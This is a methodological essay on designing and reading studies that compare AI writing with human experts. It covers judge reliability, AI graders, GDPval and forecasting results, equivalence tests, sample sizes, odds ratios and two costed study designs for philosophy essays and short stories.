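The same 70 percent agreement can also be no better than chance. In one example, both judges prefer the human essay in 68 of 100 pairs, both prefer the AI essay in 2, and they disagree on the other 30, with each judge preferring the human essay in half of those. Chance alone would produce 72 percent agreement, so kappa is −0.06.

Unreliable judges make the two sides look more equal than they are. Suppose the philosopher's essay is better than the model's in 80 percent of pairs. Judges who spot the better essay nine times out of ten will prefer the philosopher's in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent of pairs. Judges who spot it six times out of ten will prefer the philosopher's in 56 percent. Switching to the less reliable judges raises the model's win rate from 26 to 44 percent, even though its essays are the same. If judges chose at random, each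 side would win about half the pairs.

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) used 60 scripts from a physics course at Durham University, some written by people and the others by AI. Each script contained five essays of about 300 words on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Five experienced markers graded all the scripts out of 100 without knowing which were which. The human scripts averaged 66.2 and the AI scripts 66.4.

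The equal averages are weak evidence that AI writes physics essays as well as students do, because the markers barely agreed on which scripts were better. The average correlation between two markers' rankings was 0.054, where 1 would be the same order and 0 no relationship. Two markers typically gave the same script marks 6.8 points apart, while the standard deviation of all the marks was 6.1. The scripts may have been very similar in quality, or the markers may have valued different things. Either way, the same markers might also have failed to separate good students from mediocre ones.

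Using more markers improves reliability, but not enough in a case like this. If r is the reliability of one marker, the reliability of the average score from k markers is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Yeadon and colleagues put r at 0.035, so the average score from all five markers has a reliability of about 0.15. Reaching 0.7 would take 65 markers.

Other academic marking is much more consistent. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites correlations of 0.47 to 0.72 between pairs of markers who graded university exam answers blind. At a correlation of 0.5, three markers are enough for a reliability of 0.75. The MFA-trained readers in the fiction study also agreed well, at least about the fine-tuned excerpts. A pilot with a few dozen essays will show how well a project's judges agree. If agreement is close to zero, researchers should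 fix the task or the judging before paying for the full study. Longer essays or a clearer question may help judges agree.

### What AI judges can and can't do

AI judges are cheap enough to read everything several times, and they judge some kinds of work well. When Yeadon and colleagues had models mark structured physics questions, the models' rankings correlated with human marks at above 0.6, even without a reference solution. The correlation was above 0.83 for graphs, but close to zero for essays with every model and every set of instructions.

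The essay results also show how an AI judge can look accurate without being useful. At first the models marked much too harshly, and their combined marks were off by 13.4 points on average. After Yeadon and colleagues showed them five sample scripts with the human marks, the average error fell to 3.2 points, smaller than the typical gap between two human markers. But the models still couldn't rank the scripts correctly. They had learned roughly what marks people give, and a marker who gave every script 66 would have had about the same average error.

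Corsi and colleagues tested three models on 761 real psychology coursework and exam answers from three British universities. The models agreed with the official marks better than in physics, but agreement varied between universities. The best scores were 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan, on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more. GPT-5.4 had the highest score of the three models at Cambridge but the lowest at Manchester Metropolitan, so a model that passes a check at one university may still fail at another.

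All three models marked weak assignments too high and strong ones too low. In a comparison of AI with experts, this bias would understate the better side's lead. Combining the models didn't help, because they made the same mistake. Agreement between AI judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of AI's energy use that borrowed OpenAI's tasks, three AI judges agreed with each other 72 to 77 percent of the time, but that doesn't show their judgments were accurate.

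An AI judge may also favour work by related models. OpenAI built an automated grader from GPT-5 for its professional tasks, and it agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent between two experts. It agreed with experts less often when grading work by OpenAI's stronger models. AI judges can also be biased against AI work. In the physics study, the models marked AI essays lower than human ones, although the human markers saw no difference.

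AI judges can safely check word counts, find missing sections, flag essays that ignore the question and mark checklist items with definite answers. If an AI judge ranks a sample of essays as human experts did, it can extend the results to more essays on the same task, and researchers should report how closely it agreed with the experts. An AI judge should not decide whether a model writes as well as experts, because that claim is about what experts would think of the work. OpenAI takes a similar view of its grader and still recommends human experts.

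### How GDPval compares models with professionals

*GDPval* applies most of these methods on a large scale. Professionals in 44 occupations turned work they had done into 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, often with files attached, and the professional's finished work, such as a legal memo, a slide deck or a spreadsheet. At least three people reviewed every task. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average, and used these for its comparisons.

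The judges were other professionals from the same occupation. They saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the pieces and explained their rankings. Each model attempted every task three times and three judges assessed each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model.

In the first results, from autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Judges rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. They particularly liked its layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to check the appearance of its files before submitting them, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. A client may reasonably care about appearance, but it would be a poor reason to prefer one philosophy essay over another.

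OpenAI also asked other professionals to reassess GPT-5's work that had lost to the human version. In 23 percent of their ratings, they thought the model's work was better. In about 29 percent, they called it bad or catastrophic, and most often they found it acceptable but weaker than the human version. A win rate alone would not distinguish a narrow loss from advice that could hurt someone.

For each task, the AI was compared with one piece of human work, done by the person who wrote the task. That person knew the background, which was probably an advantage. OpenAI tried to include the necessary context in the requests, and GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI shortened the requests to 42 percent of their original length. The results therefore apply only to well-explained tasks.

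Scores have risen quickly since then. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9 percent in December 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Judges therefore preferred the professionals' work to GPT-5.5's in only 15.1 percent of comparisons. Even allowing for imperfect blinding and noisy judges, this is strong evidence that the model could match experienced professionals on tasks of this kind.

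In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported a different kind of score, from a version of the test called GDPval-AA v2. It used Elo ratings, which are also used in chess and are based on contestants' results against each other. Claude Fable 5 had 1,760 points, GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,748, and GPT-5.5 had 1,494. By the usual Elo formula, Fable 5 would win about 52 percent of comparisons with Sol, and Sol would win about 81 percent with GPT-5.5. Because every contestant in the table is a model, the ratings show which model is ahead but not how any of them compares with human professionals. OpenAI gave no GDPval score of either kind for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article on that model's ARC-AGI-3 puzzle results.

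### When events decide who was right

Forecasting is open-ended in one sense, because there are many ways to reason about whether a government will fall by August. But nobody has to judge the reasoning, because by September everyone knows whether the government fell. A forecaster who said 80 percent did better than one who said 30 percent if it fell, and worse if it didn't.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which covers questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. Judges getting used to AI prose or lowering their standards can't explain the change. But Metaculus chose the people and the questions, so the result is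 about these professionals and this kind of question.

Essays and novels can't be checked against later events the way forecasts can, but forecasts could help researchers test their judges. They could ask experts to rank written forecasts by the quality of the reasoning before the outcomes are known, then check whether the highly ranked ones were more accurate. If they weren't, the experts may have been rewarding confident prose, and might do the same when judging essays.

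## Sample sizes, parity and what a win rate means

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The institute compared the accuracy of the leading system, from Cassi AI, with that of the superforecasters and got a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed gap 41 percent of the time. Researchers usually call a difference significant only if that figure is below 5 percent.

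A p-value of 0.41 could come from a comparison between equal sides or from a study with too little data to detect a real gap. Suppose judges prefer a model's essay to a philosopher's in 18 of 40 comparisons, or 45 percent, with an error range of 30 to 60 percent. The difference isn't significant because the range includes 50 percent, but at the low end of the range the philosophers would be winning more than twice as often as the model.

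### Testing for parity

An equivalence test requires researchers to show evidence of parity before they claim it. They first set an equivalence margin, the largest difference they will still count as parity. With a margin of 10 points either side of 50 percent, any true win rate between 40 and 60 percent counts. They then collect the judgments, calculate a 90 percent confidence interval for the win rate, and claim parity only if the whole interval lies between 40 and 60 percent.

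*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains this procedure, which combines two tests. One rules out win rates below 40 percent and the other those above 60 percent. Each has a 5 percent chance of error, which is why the range is 90 percent rather than the usual 95.

The 18 wins out of 40 fail the test because their 90 percent range starts at 32 percent. A model with 480 wins out of 1,000 passes, with a range of 45 to 51 percent. If it had 1,920 wins out of 4,000, also 48 percent, it would pass and still be significantly worse than the philosophers, because the difference would be real but smaller than the margin.

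Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that professional forecasters led AI bots by 0.26 points per question in Metaculus's contest, with a p-value of 0.935. The p-value alone doesn't show how large the true difference could plausibly be. Together, the two numbers imply a 90 percent confidence interval from a lead of about 5.5 points for the professionals to a lead of about 5 points for the bots. That would establish parity within 6 points but not within 5, if Metaculus had chosen the margin beforehand.

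### Choosing the margin

The choice of margin can decide whether a model passes. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested whether eight models could stand in for people in a survey experiment on affordable housing. It compared how differently homeowners and renters reacted to housing being nearby, and set a margin of 0.20 points on the scale of support. One model passed at that margin. None would have passed at 0.10, and two would have at 0.25.

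Few people who claim equivalence state a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 sources claiming that a compressed model, which needs less memory, performed as well as the original. None declared a numerical margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number calculated after the evaluation.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends choosing a margin for a practical reason rather than because it is a round number. For essays, the difference between groups of people is a good guide. Suppose practising philosophers beat recent PhDs in 60 percent of comparisons. A margin of 10 points would then count the two groups as equal, which is too generous for a claim about professionals, so a margin of 5 points would be easier to defend.

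To show that a model is at least as good as the experts, researchers only have to rule out win rates below the lower limit. This half of the test is called a non-inferiority test, and it needs fewer judgments than the full test.

### How many judgments a study needs

The calculations below use 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. In an equivalence test, this means a 5 percent chance of declaring parity when the true win rate sits exactly on the margin, and an 80 percent chance of declaring it when the true rate is 50. Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion*, an online calculator, gives the formula. For a true win rate of 50 percent it becomes:

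n = 0.25 × ((1.645 + 1.282) / margin)²

The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the chosen significance and power. A margin of 0.10 requires about 214 judgments and a margin of 0.05 about 857, because halving the margin always quadruples the number.

These figures assume that the model's true win rate is 50 percent. If it is 45 percent, showing that the model is within 10 points of parity takes about 610 judgments, because the true rate is only 5 points above the 40 percent limit.

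If a model's true win rate is 55 percent, researchers need about 780 judgments to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that it differs from 50 percent. A study with 100 judgments would usually miss this difference, and researchers might then report parity.

All these numbers assume that every judgment is independent. In practice, a judge who likes polished prose may choose the model's essay again and again. If a judge makes m judgments and any two of them have a correlation of r, the required number has to be multiplied by:

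1 + (m − 1)r

If each judge makes 20 judgments and the correlation between them is 0.1, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. This raises the number of judgments from 783 to about 2,270 and the number of judges from 40 to 114.

| Aim | Independent judgments | 20 per judge, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Show parity within 10 points | 214 | 620 |
| Show parity within 5 points | 857 | 2,480 |
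| Detect a 55% win rate | 783 | 2,270 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 means that the judges' personal win rates for the model have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Twenty judgments from one judge carry about as much information as seven from seven different people. If the project can find more judges, recruiting them and giving each one fewer pairs is therefore more efficient.

Undersized studies are an old problem. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) advised language researchers to calculate sample sizes before collecting human ratings, and warned that they would probably need more raters and items than was typical.

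### Why more judges can't replace more prompts or authors

If a model is good at essays about promises and bad at essays about personal identity, its win rate depends on which questions the researchers chose. Adding judges makes the estimate of its performance on those questions more precise, but doesn't show how it would do on others.

The table shows the error range around the model's average win rate if its true win rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points and judgments are otherwise independent.

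| Prompts | Judgments | Error range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | ±11.4 points |
| 10 | 2,000 | ±9.5 points |
| 10 | 20,000 | ±9.3 points |
| 50 | 200 | ±7.8 points |
| 50 | 2,000 | ±4.7 points |

If a study has 200 judgments on 10 prompts, collecting 100 times as many judgments on the same prompts hardly helps. Spreading the original 200 over 50 prompts helps more. The number of human authors matters in the same way. A thousand judges comparing a model with two philosophers can establish how it compares with those two, but that gives little evidence about how it compares with philosophers in general.

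*New Report* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction for ordinary AI tests. It separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the broader range of questions that the set represents. The second has a wider error range because a different set of questions would have given a different score.

A statistical model with random effects takes all of this into account. For each comparison, let p be the chance that the judge prefers the AI's essay:

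log(p / (1 − p)) = average + judge + prompt + author

The "average" measures how well the AI does overall, and 0 means a 50 percent win rate. The other terms raise or lower the AI's chances of winning for a particular judge, prompt or human author. The software treats the judges, prompts and authors as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each group varies. If the authors vary a lot and there are only five of them, the error range around the average will be wide no matter how many judges took part. When several judges read the same pair, the equation also needs a term for the pair.

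In the fiction study, Chakrabarty and colleagues accounted for each reader judging many pairs, but not for three experts judging each pair. On quality, the experts agreed so well about the fine-tuned excerpts (a kappa of 0.67) that the second and third verdicts on a pair often repeated the first. If we treat 0.67 as the correlation between verdicts on the same pair, the 270 expert verdicts carry about as much information as 115 independent ones, and the error range around the 58 percent win rate widens from 52–64 percent to roughly 49–67 percent.

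In the companion paper, experts preferred the model on quality in 56 of 90 pairs by majority vote, which gives a range of 52 to 72 percent. That range assumes the pairs are independent, but each machine excerpt appeared in three of them, so the preference is borderline. On style, the same correction gives a range of 67 to 82 percent, so that preference is secure.

The general readers' preference for the model also holds after accounting for variation between authors. Across the 30 authors used for fine-tuning, the model's win rate on quality averaged 68 percent with all readers pooled, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. Two standard errors on either side of that average gives a range of roughly 64 to 73 percent, which is entirely above the 50 percent that would indicate parity. The standard error here is the standard deviation divided by the square root of 30.

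### Reading an odds ratio

Many papers report odds ratios instead of win rates. The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening, so a 75 percent chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another, so readers need to know which two odds it compares.

The fiction study reports that MFA-trained readers preferred the fine-tuned model with an odds ratio of 8.16 for style and 1.87 for quality. The paper gives the win rate for style as 74 percent, which corresponds to odds of 2.86, the square root of 8.16. Treating 8.16 itself as the odds that the model wins a comparison would instead give a win rate of 8.16 / 9.16 = 89 percent.

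The paper's statistical supplement explains the square. Each judgment enters the data as two rows, one for each excerpt, with a 1 for the excerpt the reader chose and a 0 for the other. The analysis then compares the odds that an AI row contains a 1 with the odds that a human row does. When the AI wins 74.1 percent of the time, the calculation is:

- AI rows: 0.741 / 0.259 = 2.86
- Human rows: 0.259 / 0.741 = 0.35
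- Odds ratio: 2.86 / 0.35 = 8.2

The second set of odds is always the reciprocal of the first, so dividing one by the other squares the pairwise odds. This holds in the fitted numbers, where the human rows have log-odds of −1.050 and the difference between AI and human rows is 2.100, exactly twice that size.

| Readers and question | Odds ratio | Square root | Win rate | Mistaken win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
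| MFA readers, style | 8.16 | 2.86 | 74% | 89% |
| MFA readers, quality | 1.87 | 1.37 | 58% | 65% |
| General readers, style | 16.65 | 4.08 | 80% | 94% |
| General readers, quality | 5.42 | 2.33 | 70% | 84% |

The paper also reports that experts had "six- to eight-fold preferences" for human writing over the prompted models' writing, but they picked the human excerpt about two and a half times as often as the AI one.

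Taking the square root is correct only for data set up this way. If a study uses one row per judgment, its odds may already be the pairwise odds. The safest way to check is to look for a predicted probability or a raw count of wins.

Ties can also mislead. If a model wins 40 percent of comparisons, ties 20 percent and loses 40 percent, the two sides are level, but a headline writer could truthfully claim that the model "won or tied" 60 percent. Counting each tie as half a win gives 50 percent.

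### A win rate is not a percentile

A model that beats randomly chosen experts 60 percent of the time is probably above the 60th percentile of experts, because judges make mistakes, and mistakes pull every win rate towards 50 percent.

Suppose the quality of the experts' essays follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model's essay has quality m. Its percentile is the share of the curve below m, written Φ(m). In a comparison, the judge perceives the difference between the two essays plus some noise with a standard deviation of s. Two things now vary, the expert's quality and the noise, so:

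win rate = Φ(m / √(1 + s²))

To convert a win rate to a percentile, we multiply its z-score by √(1 + s²) to get m, then look up the percentile for m. For a win rate of 60 percent, the z-score is 0.253. If s is 1, m is 0.253 × 1.414 = 0.358, which is near the 64th percentile. If s is 2, m is 0.253 × 2.236 = 0.566, which is near the 71st.

| Win rate | Percentile, no noise | Noise of 1 | Noise of 2 |
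|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50th | 50th | 50th |
| 60% | 60th | 64th | 71st |
| 70% | 70th | 77th | 88th |
| 80% | 80th | 88th | 97th |

If the noise were 2, even an essay better than 99 percent of the experts' essays would win only 85 percent of comparisons. An 85 percent win rate could therefore come from a very good essay judged carefully or an extraordinary one judged carelessly. The formula is least reliable at the top, where a few experts may be much further ahead of the rest than a bell curve implies.

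The Bradley-Terry model places each writer separately instead of assuming a bell curve. It gives everyone a strength, and the chance that A beats B is:

A's strength / (A's strength + B's strength)

Suppose three philosophers have strengths of 1, 2 and 4, and the model has a strength of 2. The model beats the first in 67 percent of comparisons, the second in 50 percent and the third in 33 percent. Its average win rate is 50 percent, but the strengths also show which philosophers are ahead of it. Software can find the strengths that best fit all the results, even if some pairs of writers were never compared directly.

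Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale, where 400 extra points mean ten times the strength. They also need error ranges. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points and Meta's Muse Wonder Full is second with 1,857, each with an error range of about plus or minus 25 points. The 9-point lead is smaller than either error range and corresponds to Claude winning 51 percent of comparisons, so the order of the top two could easily be chance.

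A single scale can't describe every set of results. If judges prefer the model to Anna, Anna to Ben, and Ben to the model, no set of strengths fits those results. This could happen if judges reward clarity in some pairs and originality in others.

### Why every study needs pairs of human essays

Studies usually use only pairs with one human and one machine text, as the fiction study did. Some of the pairs should contain two human essays, because they provide the estimate of noise required to convert a win rate to a percentile.

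To measure the noise, two judges independently read the same pair of human essays. If the essays come from the bell curve above and the judges' errors are unrelated, the chance that they choose the same essay is:

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(2 / (2 + s²)) / π

The arcsine is in radians. Judges agree on 73 percent of human pairs when the noise is 1 and on 61 percent when it is 2. A 60 percent win rate puts the model near the 64th percentile in the first case and near the 71st in the second. With 200 human pairs, the agreement rate has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is just enough to tell the two cases apart.

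Human pairs also let researchers compare practising philosophers with recent PhDs, which helps to set the margin. Researchers have to make this comparison in a pilot so that they choose the margin before seeing the main results.

Pairs with two human essays or two model essays also improve the blinding. A judge who knows that every pair contains one machine text can look for it and vote against it, and one of the MFA-trained writers admitted wanting to pick the human's text. If a quarter of the pairs contain two human essays and a few contain two by the model, a judge who spots one machine essay can't be sure who wrote the other. Researchers should tell judges that a pair can contain any combination, without giving the proportions.

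### Spread and worst cases

A model and a group of experts can have the same average score but differ greatly in consistency. Suppose a model and a group of philosophers both average 65 marks, with a standard deviation of 3 for the model and 10 for the philosophers. About 7 percent of the philosophers' essays score above 80 and another 7 percent below 50, while the model's essays almost never fall outside that range. The philosophers would therefore be the better choice for a journal that publishes only the best essays, and the model for someone who needs a dependable summary.

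The Metaculus results show the same pattern among the top forecasters. The two teams tied on average, but Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. People took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

An average score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. NIST describes two sets of questions, one about tables of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. A group of models averaged about 83 percent on both. The models answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but their scores varied more from one table question to the next. The equivalent check for essays is to have the model write several on each prompt.

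That check was not possible in the fiction study, because each fine-tuned model contributed only one excerpt. The models' win rates on quality ranged from 49 percent for imitations of Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee to 92 percent for imitations of Cheryl Strayed. Strayed may be easier to imitate, or the model imitating her may have produced one unusually good excerpt.

Serious failures need a separate count. When a failure never appears in n essays, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 / n. If none of 60 essays contains an invented quotation, for example, the true rate could still be 5 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 essays without a failure.

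### Fixing the analysis in advance

A study of essays gives researchers many chances to find a result they like. They can look at clarity or originality, at all the judges or only the senior ones, with or without the two weakest essays. If they run ten independent tests at the 5 percent level and there is no real effect in any of them, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Stopping when the result looks good also raises the risk of a false alarm. Researchers who test at five equally spaced points during data collection and stop at the first significant result have about a 14 percent chance of a false alarm instead of 5 percent.

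Preregistration limits this freedom. Before collecting any judgments, researchers publish the claim, the main measure, the margin, the number of judgments, the rules for excluding work and the planned analysis. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, asks evaluators to say what they specified in advance and how they handled multiple comparisons and early stopping. The fiction study registered its hypotheses and listed its departures from the plan, so readers can see that the team chose to compare experts' judgments of quality before collecting them. A preregistered analysis can still be wrong, and the fiction study's plan accounted for repeated judgments by the same reader but not for repeated judgments of the same pair.

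### How long a result lasts

The professionals' lead over the Metaculus bots shrank from 20 points to 1.25 in about a year, so a paper that took a year to publish would have described a gap that had almost closed. Any finding that experts beat AI therefore needs the model's name and the test date in the same sentence. Evidence that a particular model matched a particular group goes out of date more slowly, because later models are unlikely to be worse at the same task.

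Human baselines also go out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimates statistically how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human predictions date from a single point in time. It adds that those predictions came from individuals working largely alone, although superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its estimate grows less reliable with time, and planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

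Essays are easier to reuse than forecasts, because a new model can answer the same question that the philosophers did. Researchers can keep some of the human essays unpublished and compare each new model's essays with them. They should collect new judgments every time, with old human essays, old machine essays and new machine essays in the same batch, because win rates from 2026 and 2028 may reflect different judges or different standards. If the old model's win rate against the same human essays has moved from 45 to 38 percent, the judging has changed, and a new model that wins 50 percent has improved on the old one by 12 points rather than 5.

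## Two complete designs and a checklist for reporting

In at least one blind study, a model's answers scored higher than professors' answers. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly test that accompanied interviews with 16 philosophy scholars. Eleven professors and a recent OpenAI model answered philosophical questions, and the scholars scored the anonymised answers out of 5. In 2023 the professors averaged 3.45 and GPT-3.5 averaged 2.85. In 2025 the professors averaged 3.91, while GPT-4.5 averaged 4.35 and outscored them on all six qualities in the scoring guide, including originality.

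The study still can't show that the model writes better philosophy than professors. Each professor answered one question, assigned at random, while the model answered all of them, so the two averages cover different questions. Participants received 40 yuan a year, about $6, which gives a professor little incentive to put in effort. In 2023 only four of the 16 judges were professors, and three were undergraduates.

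Avoiding these faults takes more people and much more money. The table sets out one study for philosophy and one for fiction, using the tiers of baseliner described earlier. Every number in the two designs is invented, except the price of running the model.

| | Philosophy | Fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to test | Model X writes ethics essays as well as practising philosophers | Model X writes short stories as well as leading authors |
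| Population | Authors in 15 named ethics journals in the past five years | The 160 people shortlisted for three named prizes in the past ten years |
| Main writers | 64, drawn at random | The 48 who accept, after the team invites all 160 |
| Comparison writers | 20 recent PhDs | 24 practising novelists, drawn at random |
| Task | 2,500 words on one of 32 questions | A complete story of 3,000 to 4,000 words on any subject |
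| Time | One supervised day, then three weeks | Six months, or an unpublished story the author already has |
| Judges | 64 other authors from the same journals | 72 magazine editors and published authors |
| Judgments, model against main writers | 512 (8 per pair) | 576 (12 per pair) |
| Judgments on control pairs | 256 | 216 |
| Margin | 10 points | 12.5 points |

### Philosophy essays by practising philosophers

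Two of the 64 philosophers write on each question. The model writes a separate essay for comparison with each of theirs, so that one lucky essay can't decide several comparisons. Both sides can use the same library and search tools, but the philosophers can't use AI. The team develops the model's prompt on practice questions and then freezes it, and the model chooses which of its drafts to submit.

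The team sets the margin with a pilot. The 20 recent PhDs and 20 of the practising philosophers write first, and judges prefer the practising philosophers' essays in 70 percent of comparisons, 20 points above an even split. The team decides that it can ignore a shortfall of at most half that lead, or 10 points, so the model must be shown to win more than 40 percent of comparisons. The team reuses the pilot essays in the main study, with new judges.

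Ruling out a win rate below 40 percent takes 155 independent judgments, if the true rate is 50 percent and the team wants an 80 percent chance of success. These judgments won't be independent, because eight people read each pair and each person reads eight of the pairs. If verdicts on the same pair have a correlation of 0.25, and one judge's verdicts on different pairs have a correlation of 0.05, the number rises to:

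155 × (1 + 7 × 0.25 + 7 × 0.05) = 155 × 3.1 = 480

The 512 judgments are slightly more than the study needs. If the pilot had found a lead of only 10 points, the margin would shrink to 5 points and the study would need about four times as many essays and judgments.

Of the 256 control judgments, 160 compare two practising philosophers on the same question, which measures how noisy the judges are. Another 80 compare practising philosophers with recent PhDs, and 16 compare two essays by the model.

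The team follows the blinding steps described earlier but should expect many judges to recognise the model's essays. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four reviewers correctly identified 79 percent of AI-written research proposals and 72 percent of human ones. If the reviewers never answered "don't know", the blinding indexes are 0.58 and 0.44, well above the usual warning level of 0.2. The budget therefore includes the random-label test described earlier.

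Suppose the model wins 246 of the 512 comparisons, or 48 percent. Allowing for the correlations, the 90 percent interval runs from 42 to 54 percent. Judges also prefer the practising philosophers to the recent PhDs in 54 of 80 comparisons, so they can detect a difference in expertise. The team can then write:

"Model X, tested in May, wrote 2,500-word ethics essays about as well as philosophers who had recently published in 15 named journals. In blind comparisons, other philosophers who met the same publication criterion preferred the model's essay 48 percent of the time (512 comparisons, 90 percent interval 42 to 54, with a margin of 10 points fixed in advance)."

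The result doesn't extend to the best philosophers or to the philosophy of mind. It also doesn't show that the essays deserve publication, which depends on the judges' grades.

A version with 20 philosophers, six judges per pair, and no pilot or recent PhDs would cost about $61,000. Its 120 judgments would carry as much information as 48 independent ones, so the 90 percent interval would extend 12 points either side of the result. Even with an exact tie, the interval would run from 38 to 62 percent. Because that is wider than the 40 to 60 percent range, the team could not claim parity. It would still usually detect a large gap, such as a true win rate of 30 or 70 percent.

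### Short stories by leading authors

The fiction design gives both sides an open brief because deciding what a story is about is part of a novelist's work, and the 450-word imitations left that decision out. But judges then have to compare stories on unrelated subjects, so their taste in subjects adds noise.

Authors keep all rights and may submit a story they have never published. If they finished it after ChatGPT's release, the team asks for the draft history. The model writes 48 stories in separate sessions, without fine-tuning on the participants' books. Models reuse names, and a judge who sees the same heroine's name in three stories will guess that a model wrote them. The team should not change the names, since choosing them was part of the task, but should report how often judges mention them.

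As in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, judges say which text is better written and give a written reason. The researchers ran the reasons through an AI detector and excluded people who had used AI to write them. They also excluded readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, a limit that should be much higher for two full stories. Most of the judges in this design are editors, to avoid relying on the shared taste of MFA graduates. Anyone who thinks they recognise an author says so, and the team reports the result with and without those verdicts.

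In the pilot, judges prefer leading authors to practising novelists in 75 percent of comparisons. The margin is half of that 25-point lead over an even split, or 12.5 points. Fiction judges may agree more than philosophers do, so the team assumes a correlation of 0.4 between verdicts on the same pair. Strong agreement makes each pair easier to measure, but extra judges then add less information, so the team needs 99 × (1 + 11 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.05), or about 569 judgments.

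This time the model wins 213 of 576 comparisons, or 37 percent, and the team can write:

"Editors and published authors preferred short stories by 48 prize-shortlisted authors to stories by Model X in 63 percent of 576 blind comparisons (95 percent interval 54 to 72). We tested Model X in May. We invited 160 authors, and 112 did not take part."

The second sentence has to stay, because the authors who refused may write better or worse than those who accepted.

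The control pairs also allow an estimate that the team didn't set out to make. Leading authors beat practising novelists by odds of 3 to 1, but beat Model X by only 1.7 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these odds imply that Model X would beat the practising novelists in about 64 percent of comparisons. No judge compared the two directly, so the estimate is a good reason to run that study but too indirect to report as a result.

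If the team could recruit only 24 leading authors, each lending an unpublished story for $1,000, the study would cost about $70,000. It would be too small to show parity, even with more judges. If verdicts on the same pair have a correlation of 0.4, even unlimited verdicts on 24 pairs give at most as much information as 24 / 0.4 = 60 independent verdicts, and the team needs 99 to show parity. The smaller study could still show that the authors are far ahead of the AI.

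### What the two studies cost

| Item | Philosophy | Fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Main writers | 64 × $2,000 = $128,000 | 48 × $4,000 = $192,000 |
| Bonuses for the best quarter | 16 × $1,000 = $16,000 | 12 × $1,000 = $12,000 |
| Comparison writers | 20 × $1,200 = $24,000 | 24 × $2,500 = $60,000 |
| Pilot judging | 120 × $75 = $9,000 | 120 × $75 = $9,000 |
| Main judging, with controls | 768 × $75 = $57,600 | 792 × $75 = $59,400 |
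| Random-label test | 200 × $45 = $9,000 | 200 × $45 = $9,000 |
| Supervision and draft checks | 84 × $100 = $8,400 | 72 × $100 = $7,200 |
| Coordinator and statistician | $42,000 | $50,000 |
| Running the model | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| **Total** | **$297,000** | **$400,600** |

The philosophers' fee assumes 20 hours at $100 an hour. Judging two essays takes about 45 minutes, and judging two stories takes slightly longer. The authors' fee is the least certain figure, because some leading authors would refuse at any price.

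The model is cheap by comparison. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives Astra's price as $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) read and $40 per million written. If the model reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 per essay, each essay costs $24. Developing the prompt roughly doubles the bill.

### What to write without an expert baseline

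Many teams can't afford even the cheaper versions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, cover this case. A report without a human baseline should explain why one was not appropriate or feasible, then offer another point of comparison and explain that too. The advice works just as well for essays. A team might write:

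"Three ethicists read ten essays by Model X, knowing that AI wrote them, and thought four were good enough to send to a journal. We could not afford to commission essays from philosophers, so we don't know how Model X compares with them. The ethicists preferred its essays to those of last year's model in 24 of 30 comparisons."

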